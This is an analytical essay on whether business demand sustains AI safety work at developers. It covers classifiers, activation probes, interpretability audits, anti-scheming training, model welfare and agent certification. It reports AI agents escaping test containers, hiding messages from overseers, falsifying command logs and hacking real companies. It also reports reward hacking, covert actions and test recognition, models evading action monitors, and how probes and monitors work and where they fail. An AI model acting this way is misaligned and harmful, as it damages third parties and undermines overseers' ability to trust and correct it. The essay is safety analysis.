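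After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in September. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software searches them for misuse. The software sends any alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read them. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so Anthropic also had a competitor to match.

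Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, but the customer pays for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to provide staff to handle the alerts. A developer short of money might like this arrangement because it shifts some of the cost of human review to customers.

The system should work well if a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to know about the theft. In that case the monitoring protects the bank, as the buyer, as well as outsiders. It works less well if the person who reads the alerts is also planning the attack.

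From September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without having their data stored, although the system replacing the old rule was not due until later that autumn. When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, some security customers could still use that exemption while they waited for the new system. In the meantime, Anthropic was less able to spot misuse spread across those customers' accounts. Anthropic made this concession in a quarter when its revenue was growing fast, so a developer losing customers would probably concede at least as much.

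### Removing skills during training

Classifiers don't protect a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers, and the developer can't recall the copies. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, has warned that the growing hacking ability of such models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

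Moonshot, a Chinese developer, therefore tried to limit its model's hacking ability during training. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and later practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which launched in October 2026, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that pushed the limits of hacking ability.

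Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from the company's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cut in hacking skills undid only about a sixth of the new model's improvement. But it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

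The removal doesn't seem to have hurt Kimi much in ordinary programming. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But the removal did put Kimi behind DeepSeek's rival open model on the hacking test, where Moonshot measured DeepSeek's score at 85.7%. Some customers would care, because a company can use hacking skills to find flaws in its own software. In the same release, Moonshot advertised a fall in false claims from 23.4% to 8.3%, the kind of safety improvement every buyer wants.

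Removing hacking material from the training data costs money during training but adds nothing to the cost of running the model. Moonshot also can't quietly undo the removal in copies that people have already downloaded, though someone with the missing material could train the hacking skills back in. To save money, a developer would have to leave the material in its next model's training data. Few customers would object, so the company's main reasons to keep removing it would be its own principles and pressure from governments.

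### What a cost-cutter would loosen first

Switching off a cheap classifier would be a poor way to save money. In the example above, it would save $10m a year, while laying off half of the 100 people who maintain the classifier would save $50m. A developer might also be forbidden or unwilling to sell the model without the classifier. Developers are more likely to reduce the safety margin and cut the work around the classifier.

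The safety margin, which Anthropic describes as adjustable, would probably be cut first, because narrowing it costs almost nothing and pleases customers. Storage and human review would be next, since business customers dislike storage and review requires staff. The developer might then test and update its biology and hacking classifiers less often. Protection against leaks and hidden instructions would be less likely to be cut, because losing it would hurt the customers themselves.

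A fall in false refusals doesn't prove that a developer has loosened its safeguards. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier blocks 5,000 harmless requests and misses 5 dangerous ones. A better-trained classifier might block 1,000 harmless requests and still miss 5 dangerous ones. The old classifier with a higher threshold might also block 1,000 harmless requests but miss 30 dangerous ones. Customers would see 80% fewer false refusals in both cases.

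Anthropic's two changes in 2026 illustrate the difficulty. For biology, it rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. This seems like an improvement, though Anthropic published the fall in interruptions without saying how many dangerous requests each version missed. For hacking, part of the fall came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. This loosened the safeguards, though perhaps harmlessly if weaker models could already find many of the same flaws.

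Other changes would be easier to see. If a developer switched off its biology classifier, outside testers would soon notice the model answering questions it used to refuse. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and US government researchers tested its old and new hacking safeguards in June. Business customers would know about a change to data storage because it affects their contracts.

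Users can also see when Fable passes a request to a weaker model, because Anthropic tells them. Other safeguards can be less visible. *Behold Mythos!* reports that at launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic later changed this safeguard to pass those requests to an Opus model instead. If a developer had quietly weakened the original safeguard, users would have had trouble noticing, because they had no normal answer to compare with the worse one.

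Outsiders can test the weights of open models directly. NIST, the US standards institute, measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, though with a single set of 41 tasks. But only Moonshot has the version of K3.1 Pro trained on all the data, with nothing removed. If Moonshot's next model scored 90%, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the company had removed less material or built a more capable model.

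Cuts to the team that maintains a classifier would be the hardest to detect. As Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out, customers depend on Fable's safeguards but don't operate them. Slow repairs would be one clue. In June, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the export controls. If a developer took three months to fix a similar weakness, outsiders would have good reason to ask how many people were still working on the classifier.

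## Where long-horizon research has found a product use

Anthropic's classifiers came to need little compute partly because interpretability researchers had learned how to build good probes. If other long-horizon research has become useful in the same way, a developer that cut all of it would damage safeguards it wanted to keep. Interpretability has found the most use in products, while model welfare has found hardly any.

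### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model in turn computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. These numbers hold information about the text's meaning, including whether someone is asking for help with a cyberattack.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

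score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are activations, the w's are weights, and b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. Suppose a tiny model produces three activations for a token: 2, −1 and 0.5. If the weights are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, and b is −1, then s is 0.7 and the score is 0.67. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, the probe would flag the token. To find the weights, engineers run the model on thousands of conversations labeled harmful or harmless, and a computer adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels.

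A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has to compute anyway. A second language model would have to process the whole conversation again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that this could double the cost if the second model were about as capable as the first. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 adjustable numbers. The model it monitors, made by the start-up Reflection AI, uses 23 billion for each token, about 66,000 times as many.

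Probes still take computing power to run. Reflection AI's system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 people using the model at once, running the probe on the same chips as the model reduced output by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own chip cut the loss to 0.6% but raised the number of chips from four to five.

### Probes in products

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers helped build probes that now guard Gemini against people who want help with cyberattacks. They first had to make the probes detect short harmful requests in long documents. Suppose a 20,000-token document contains a 20-token request for malware. If the probe gives each of those 20 tokens a raw score of 10 and every other token 0, the document's average is 0.01, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of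 them.

The best probes tested were about as accurate as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the language model only when the probe's result was uncertain gave better results than using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who kept adapting.

Anthropic did something similar. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes could match the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computing. Anthropic's later system, which added about 1% to running costs, uses a probe to screen every conversation.

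Reflection AI's probe outperformed a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 at finding harm within long sessions. When Alfano and colleagues set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the monitor caught 72.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Kimi K3 had no special training for the task. On single requests, language models did better when few false alarms were acceptable.

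These uses give interpretability researchers some protection from budget cuts, because a probe reads the activations of one model and a developer generally has to build a new one for each major release. But keeping probes up to date may not take many people. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, to search for better probe designs, and it found one that beat the standard probes.

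Some companies pay for interpretability directly. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, built detectors of personal data for the Japanese online retailer Rakuten. The detectors use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. After training on made-up data, the detectors worked better on real data than the alternatives did. Rakuten has reason to want them because leaked addresses would harm its customers.

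Goodfire raised $50m in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. The funding shows that investors expected a market, but sales would be stronger evidence of one. A start-up that depends on investment could also run out of money in the same crash that forced developers to cut their own teams.

### Audits before release

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used a new interpretability tool to look for dangerous behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The tool starts with two copies of the model. One receives an activation and describes it in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards them for a close match, so the description has to contain real information about the activation.

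The tool found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods. Someone who read only the model's answers would have missed these cases. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use.

An audit like this gives interpretability some of the protection that dangerous-capability evaluations have, but that protection depends on how much Anthropic trusts the tool. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of recent trends in the field, points out that researchers cannot trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. A manager who needed to save money could decide that ordinary behavioural tests were good enough.

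### What still has no buyer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability originally set out to reverse-engineer models by working out what their internal parts compute and how those parts produce their behaviour. A complete account might let researchers predict what a model would do in untested situations.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team in this field and worked on the Gemini probes, has largely given up on that goal. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that the most ambitious version is "probably dead" because Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

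In late 2025 Nanda's team turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that researchers should measure their progress on proxy tasks, present-day tasks that stand in for a future safety problem. One example was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that noticed when it was being tested. In this case, adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations to change its behaviour worked better than more complicated methods.

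Nanda defended the change as a better way to make advanced AI safe, and Alphabet was not short of money, so this was not a budget cut. Pragmatic work also isn't the same as product work; no customer, for example, had asked Anthropic to make Claude stop noticing tests. But a team that works on today's models and measures its results will defend its budget more easily than one that hopes to understand a model completely in fifteen years.

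Full reverse engineering of AI models might have buyers if it worked. Wiblin mentions autonomous military equipment, where nobody can tell which models, if any, deserve such authority. An army might pay a great deal for a reliable answer, while a bank would probably accept the test results developers can already supply.

### Scheming and the trouble with tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for scheming, tried to train the behaviour out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini (Schoen et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They taught the models written rules against covert action, which means secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, and trained them to reason about those rules before acting. For example, a model might act covertly by deliberately doing badly on a test, because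 it has read that a high score will keep it from being released, and then hiding what it did.

The researchers compared the models before and after training in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training scenarios:

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell about thirtyfold, but at least some of the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests rather than greater honesty. After training, the models' reasoning more often included statements that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen those statements, and more common when they weakened them.

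Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises some of them. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 0.4%. Customers' work does not look like a test, so they would see a rate of 2%, five times as high.

Researchers can partly get around the problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models were more likely than older ones to get past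 a monitor that saw only their actions.

The institute said that no other method could yet fully replace visible reasoning. An earlier UK AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 interviews with experts and treated oversight as something developers need to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. A company that sells agents has to do all three. If written reasoning becomes less informative, tools that read activations and research on what models hide should become more valuable to that company.

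### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 three developers found that their models had broken into real computer systems. Before then, most evidence of scheming had come from artificial tests, so a sceptical manager could treat it as a curiosity.

The best known case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It began as an internal exercise to measure the models' hacking abilities, according to The National's *AI model escapes and hacks another company during testing* (2026). Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, draws on an independent investigation and OpenAI's own account. He writes that about 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in separate containers, but they built a message board inside a store of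 software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They also falsified records of the commands they had run.

Anthropic's case involved a badly configured test. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* (2026) reported that Claude models had been told they were in a simulation but had internet access. One model stole credentials, and another uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded. An older model kept attacking after it suspected that its target was real.

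Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies on separate occasions. Google's Heather Adkins explained that Gemini found information online and guessed passwords for websites "it thought were part of the test" (Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*).

These cases differ in how much they have to do with scheming. If Google's explanation is right, Gemini made a mistake about what it had permission to do, and ordinary security engineers might prevent a repeat by isolating the tests better. The model that carried on after suspecting its target was real is more worrying, because better information about its situation did not stop it. OpenAI's agents came closest to scheming, since they hid what they had done.

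Customers have good reason to care about all three. Agents used at work often have passwords, internet access and a goal they can satisfy in the wrong way. Suppose a retailer asks an agent to reduce late deliveries, and the agent changes the promised dates in the database. The figures improve, and the retailer finds out when shoppers complain. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model gets a good score without doing what people wanted.

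Goodfire tested three leading open models on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Customers should not expect their agents to cheat that often, because these were benchmark tasks and the count includes cases where a model copied a remembered solution instead of working one out. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, which gives it a reason to emphasise the problem.

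To detect the cheating, Goodfire's researchers compared a model's average activations on simple examples of honest and dishonest code. The difference between the averages gave them a pattern to look for, which was also strongly active on text about gaming a speed test or hiding information. Probes built this way caught some cheating that a language model missed when it read the agents' reasoning. A developer could use these probes to stop a training run before it rewards a model for cheating, which would give customers an agent more likely to do the job properly.

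When a criminal uses a model to attack a company, the developer can blame the criminal. There was no malicious user to blame in these incidents, because nobody had asked Gemini to break into the three companies. Suppose a developer expects two such break-ins a year, each costing it $5m in compensation and repairs. Research that prevented both would save $10m a year, the full cost of the scheming project in the earlier example, even if no customer paid more for the product.

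Misbehaviour can also keep a valuable model out of use. OpenAI reported that it had paused access to an internal model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, after noticing unwanted behaviour that its standard evaluations had missed. It wrote new evaluations, strengthened the model's safeguards and then restored access. If the model was doing useful research, the pause delayed that work, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to employ people who could find and fix the problem quickly.

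In September 2026 OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines cover investigations of misaligned behaviour. If OpenAI made this requirement binding on itself, research on scheming would become a condition of training new models, which would give that research strong protection from budget cuts. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and a company short of money could settle for shorter documents.

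The commercial argument also covers only part of the field. Customers and victims give a developer reasons to stop today's agents from cheating and breaking into computer systems, but much less reason to study whether a far more capable model could behave perfectly for two years and then turn on its developer. That work still depends on executives who worry about this possibility, although companies that let models do safety research have a reason to worry too.

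### Model welfare

Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. In Claude's constitution, a document used to train the model, the company writes that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally, but considers the question serious enough to justify caution. It does not claim that Claude is conscious.

Most of the measures that have followed are cheap. Anthropic lets some models end abusive conversations, and it has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it would cost about $480 a year. In February 2026 the company held a "retirement interview" with Claude Opus 3 to ask about its preferences. Its answers expressed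 a wish to go on sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a blog.

Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic's rules have also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases. People can still lose their temper with Claude, write dark fiction with it or test it for research, so few paying customers are likely to leave over the rule.

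Suleyman objects to much of this for reasons unrelated to cost. He believes that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness probably requires a living body. He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, arguing that a model trained on a document that calls its moral status uncertain will express that uncertainty, and that this is no evidence of what the model is like inside.

Suleyman's greatest concern is that a model that has learned that its welfare matters may act as if it has a right to freedom, and that people might then be unable to contain it. He asks readers to imagine the agents that attacked Hugging Face also believing that humans had imprisoned them unfairly. He repeated the argument on a podcast shortly before December, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

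The point about circularity is a good one, because what Claude says about its feelings is poor evidence after that kind of training. But that isn't a reason to stop the research, because researchers could look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says, for example by comparing its reports with its activations. The claim that consciousness needs a living body is more speculative, as Suleyman accepts when he writes that the science is not settled.

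The argument about control is harder to judge. The agents in his example were OpenAI's, and they were trying to get a better score on a benchmark. They deceived people and escaped without needing any belief in their own rights, so the incident shows that welfare training isn't necessary for this sort of behaviour, but not whether it would make the behaviour worse. Researchers could test that by training two copies of a model, one with the passages about welfare and one without, and comparing how often each resists shutdown.

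EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported that Microsoft, which competes with Anthropic, would not adopt welfare measures comparable to Anthropic's, and that Suleyman would oppose them as long as he held his job. A developer can evidently sell AI without a welfare programme, so competition puts little pressure on Anthropic to keep its own.

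The law also seems to give model welfare research little protection. No major government is known to require developers to look after their models' welfare. Anthropic's directors have to weigh the interests of stockholders, affected people and humanity, but not those of its models. They could argue that paying for welfare research is part of developing AI responsibly, but they could also cancel it with little justification.

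Some of the measures have a small commercial use. When Anthropic promised to preserve old models, it also mentioned users who value a particular model. A model that can leave an abusive conversation may deter some people the company would rather not serve. Employees who care about the question might be upset if Anthropic dropped it.

If Anthropic cut its budget, its welfare measures would probably outlast its welfare research. Keeping model weights, leaving a rule in the terms of use and letting Claude end a conversation cost almost nothing, so cancelling them would save very little and bring bad publicity. Dismissing five researchers who cost $1m each would save $5m a year, and Anthropic could still truthfully list all its welfare measures.

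### Keeping the team and changing the agenda

A product use can save a research team while changing what it studies. The misuse probes for Gemini check what users ask, and Reflection AI's probe checks the whole session for signs of user misuse. Neither project tested whether a model could deliberately hide its intentions from a probe. Alfano and colleagues call this an open question, particularly if developers train models against the probe's scores. A company could therefore keep improving its probes and learn little about whether they would catch a scheming model.

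*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that much of the harm to interpretability research comes from the choice of measure. If interpretability has to compete on performance with simpler methods that don't use the model's internals, the work that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual neurons, the small units inside a model, could detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a manager who wanted a better filter might have ended the project there. But the neurons also helped the researchers examine "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing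 it, which a developer would want to know before publishing a model's weights.

Other critics doubt that anyone can choose the right research in advance. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post in which Nanda's team explained its new approach, asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their theories before inventing them. The history of probes partly supports this doubt. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, when no chatbots needed safeguards, and the idea took about a decade to reach Gemini. At a discount rate of 30%, a dollar received in ten years is worth about seven cents today, so a company using that rate would almost certainly have rejected the project.

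That example is easy to pick in hindsight because people have forgotten the ideas from 2016 that led nowhere. Nanda's approach also has an advantage unrelated to funding, because researchers who test their ideas on real tasks find out sooner when they are wrong. Researchers who study scheming have benefited from contact with products too. After the break-ins, they could study real misbehaviour instead of misbehaviour prompted by invented memos about a model's replacement.

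The turn towards practical work is therefore reasonable while a company can also afford long-horizon research. It becomes riskier when money is short, because it also lets managers see which people they can do without. Suppose 12 of an interpretability team's 20 researchers work on probes and audits, while the other 8 study how models work in general and how a model might evade a probe. A developer could dismiss those 8 without weakening any safeguard or delaying any launch. The team would keep its name, its leader and most of its staff but lose nearly all of its long-horizon research.

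## Whether business customers pay for safety

Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 of them each spend over $1m a year, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a report for investors. If those customers insisted on good safeguards, Anthropic could not cut its safety spending below what those safeguards require without losing sales.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". An Anthropic information sheet presents the company's research on the inner workings of models as a way to keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises". The forms and contracts that banks use to choose a supplier mostly cover other subjects, though a bank might find such research reassuring.

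### What buyers ask for

A large company usually begins vetting a supplier with a security questionnaire, which can include hundreds of questions about passwords, encryption and what the supplier would do after a data breach. Suppliers answer many of the questions by providing a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines how they protect customers' data. Some also hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that a company has decided who is responsible for AI risks and reviews those risks regularly.

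Customers can learn little about how an AI agent behaves from SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that SOC 2 leaves out risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions, and that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around the AI. AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025, attempts to fill this gap.

The contract also includes promises about uptime, data and money. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Data-retention terms limit how long the developer may keep a customer's conversations. Under an indemnity, the developer promises to cover the customer's losses, usually if someone sues the customer over the product.

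| What the buyer asks for | Work the developer has to pay for | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire, SOC 2 report | Access controls, encryption, audits | The buyer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Risk assessments, internal reviews | The buyer, and others if the assessments cover them |
| Uptime terms | Spare capacity, engineers on call | The buyer |
| Data-retention limits | Deleting or separating records | The buyer, sometimes at others' expense |
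| Indemnities | Lawyers, filters for copied text | The buyer, and people with a claim against it |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Tests for hidden instructions, leaks, false statements and unauthorised actions | Mostly the buyer and its own customers |

Nothing in the table clearly requires research on scheming or model welfare. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company could list scheming among its risks, but the company would decide how much research to do.

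Some contract terms can even reduce safety. Limits on data retention make it harder to spot misuse spread across several accounts, as Anthropic found with Fable. Uptime terms might discourage a developer from switching off a model that starts behaving strangely. Unless the contract exempted it, a six-hour pause to investigate would use up more than eight months of allowed downtime.

### A certificate for AI agents

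The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, wrote the AIUC-1 standard. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 controls, or specific requirements, in the January 2026 version. Fifteen concern accountability, 12 safety, nine security, seven data and privacy, and four reliability. The remaining two, under the heading "Society", call for guardrails against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

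Two controls out of 49 is about 4%, but the number of controls is a poor measure of cost, because one good classifier may cost more than ten written policies. A bigger weakness is that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society groups, according to Zeltser. A company might therefore pass by describing its chemical weapons filter, without anyone trying to get past it.

A few controls come close to long-horizon research. Companies must keep "model cards, datasheets, and interpretability reports", but this seems to mean filing reports rather than doing new research. Outside testers must also check for deceptive outputs and unauthorised actions at least every three months. These tests might catch an agent that cheats carelessly, but may miss one that detects it is being tested. The list of harmful outputs includes "distressed outputs", apparently because they might upset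 customers, but no control addresses whether the model itself could be distressed.

In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, the company AIUC argued that banks should not rely on logs of a model's reasoning, because the reasoning may not match what the model did. The submission, *Response to Consultation*, recommended recording the model's actions instead, including which tools it used, with whose permission, and what happened.

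One of its examples is an agent that tries to issue a refund without permission. The bank could restrict the agent to approved payment tools, limit the size and number of refunds, and record each attempt. A tester would then try to make the agent break those limits. If the limits were $200 per refund and ten refunds a day, the bank could lose at most $2,000 a day, whether the agent was confused or deliberately cheating.

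This approach is sensible for the bank, and it lets customers buy protection against a scheming agent without paying for research on scheming. It would help much less if a developer's own agents were writing the training code for its next model. A subtle flaw in that code could affect everything the new model did, and it is hard to think of an equivalent to the $200 limit.

Much of the money spent on certificates also goes to companies other than the frontier developers. An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, whose maker may have built it on another company's model. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether the finished system is properly controlled. The agent's maker must also check its model supplier, but LatticeFlow describes that check as covering data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance, so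 a model developer could pass it without employing any alignment researchers.

AIUC-1 would give product-linked safeguards some protection during budget cuts, because AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. If a company dismissed the engineers who maintain its defences against hidden instructions, its written policies would look the same, but the next tests might show within three months that the defences had fallen behind new attacks.

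How much protection this gives depends on how strict the tester is. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Sigman (2026) says in *What is AIUC-1?* that AIUC also helps companies fix their problems before it tests them, and that most organisations complete the whole process in four to eight weeks. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies taking money from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis.

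AIUC's founders reply that if they certify bad agents, they will have to pay the insurance claims. That should correct lenient testing for common failures such as mistaken refunds, because the claims would arrive soon. It is a much weaker check on tests for rare disasters, since AIUC could be too lenient for years before any claim arrived.

It is also unclear how many buyers want the certificate. Sigman writes that customers increasingly consider AI governance when evaluating suppliers, but Sigman works for Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises a similar service, which suggests that a second audit firm expects customers. Zeltser writes more cautiously that demand from buyers "would be" the clearest reason to get certified.

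### What buyers worry about and what they purchase

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* draws on a survey of 820 buyers in the first half of 2026. Of these buyers, 55% named reliability and hallucinations as a top challenge, and 53% named privacy and security. Both problems would hurt the buyer, so the answers are consistent with customers wanting safeguards for themselves.

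But the survey measures what buyers worry about, which may differ from what they will pay for. A finance director could name hallucinations as the biggest challenge and still choose the cheapest model. To measure willingness to pay, a researcher could offer buyers a model and a more expensive version with an extra safeguard, then count how many chose the more expensive version.

In 2025, the security company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180m, and its competitor Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. Both start-ups sold tools to protect AI systems from attacks such as hidden instructions. The buyers evidently expected businesses to pay for this protection.

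Strong demand for safeguards does not necessarily protect safety jobs at the frontier developers. If a bank can buy a filter from F5, it depends less on the filter that comes with the model. Security companies could then hire engineers to meet the demand while developers cut their own. Developers would keep an advantage in probes, though, because an outside company usually can't read the activations of a closed model.

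### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn the risk of an unlikely accident into a yearly expense for the developer. If an insurer charged less for a model with better safeguards, those safeguards would save the developer money even in years without an accident. However, an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has no financial reason to reward a developer for preventing losses above that limit.

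Suppose a developer has a $1 billion insurance policy and faces a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The insurer's expected payout is $10,000 a year, so a safeguard that halved the risk should reduce the premium by about $5,000. Suppose the developer also has a 10% chance each year of a $5m claim over an ordinary error. Halving that risk should reduce the premium by $250,000. The second safeguard would save the developer 50 times as much in premiums, although the first would prevent 20 times as much expected damage.

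Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Nolan reported that the company also warned that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry.

Insurance coverage can also run out well before a catastrophe. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives who are sued over how they run the company. This insurance gives executives a reason to be careful about what they tell shareholders, but it has less to do with whether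 the model is safe.

Many customers have gaps in their own insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to ordinary business liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. A business with that exclusion has more reason to ask its AI supplier for an indemnity or to buy a special policy, and therefore perhaps a certificate.

Anthropic disclosed that it has given some uncapped indemnities, according to Sellers. An uncapped indemnity can give a developer a strong reason to prevent the harm it covers, because the developer's losses have no fixed limit short of bankruptcy. It may also protect people other than the customer. If a bank's assistant leaked a client's records and the client sued the bank, the bank could recover its losses from the developer. The indemnity would give the developer little reason to prevent a nerve agent attack by a user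 with no connection to the bank, because nobody would have a reason to sue the bank.

### Whether customers leave

Customers might not ask for safety in a contract but might still leave a supplier they no longer trust. The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether they do.

OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It says its annualised revenue from business customers doubled that quarter. Anthropic removed its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in February, and its revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. In April it had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to spending data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

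These figures rule out a large loss of customers, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. If a company were on track to grow its revenue by 150%, losing customers worth 2% of its sales over a broken promise would only reduce that growth to 145%. Large businesses also need time to change suppliers, so some that were unhappy in July might not leave until the following year.

OpenAI's customers also had little reason to leave, because the agents had harmed another company. An agent that deleted customers' own files would be a better test. The Morningstar analyst Rolfes thinks agent failures are an operational risk that grows as agents gain access to real systems, and that such failures could slow deployments or damage businesses' trust in Anthropic. If that happened, questionnaires might start to include questions about agents that hide what they have done, which would increase commercial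 demand for research on scheming.

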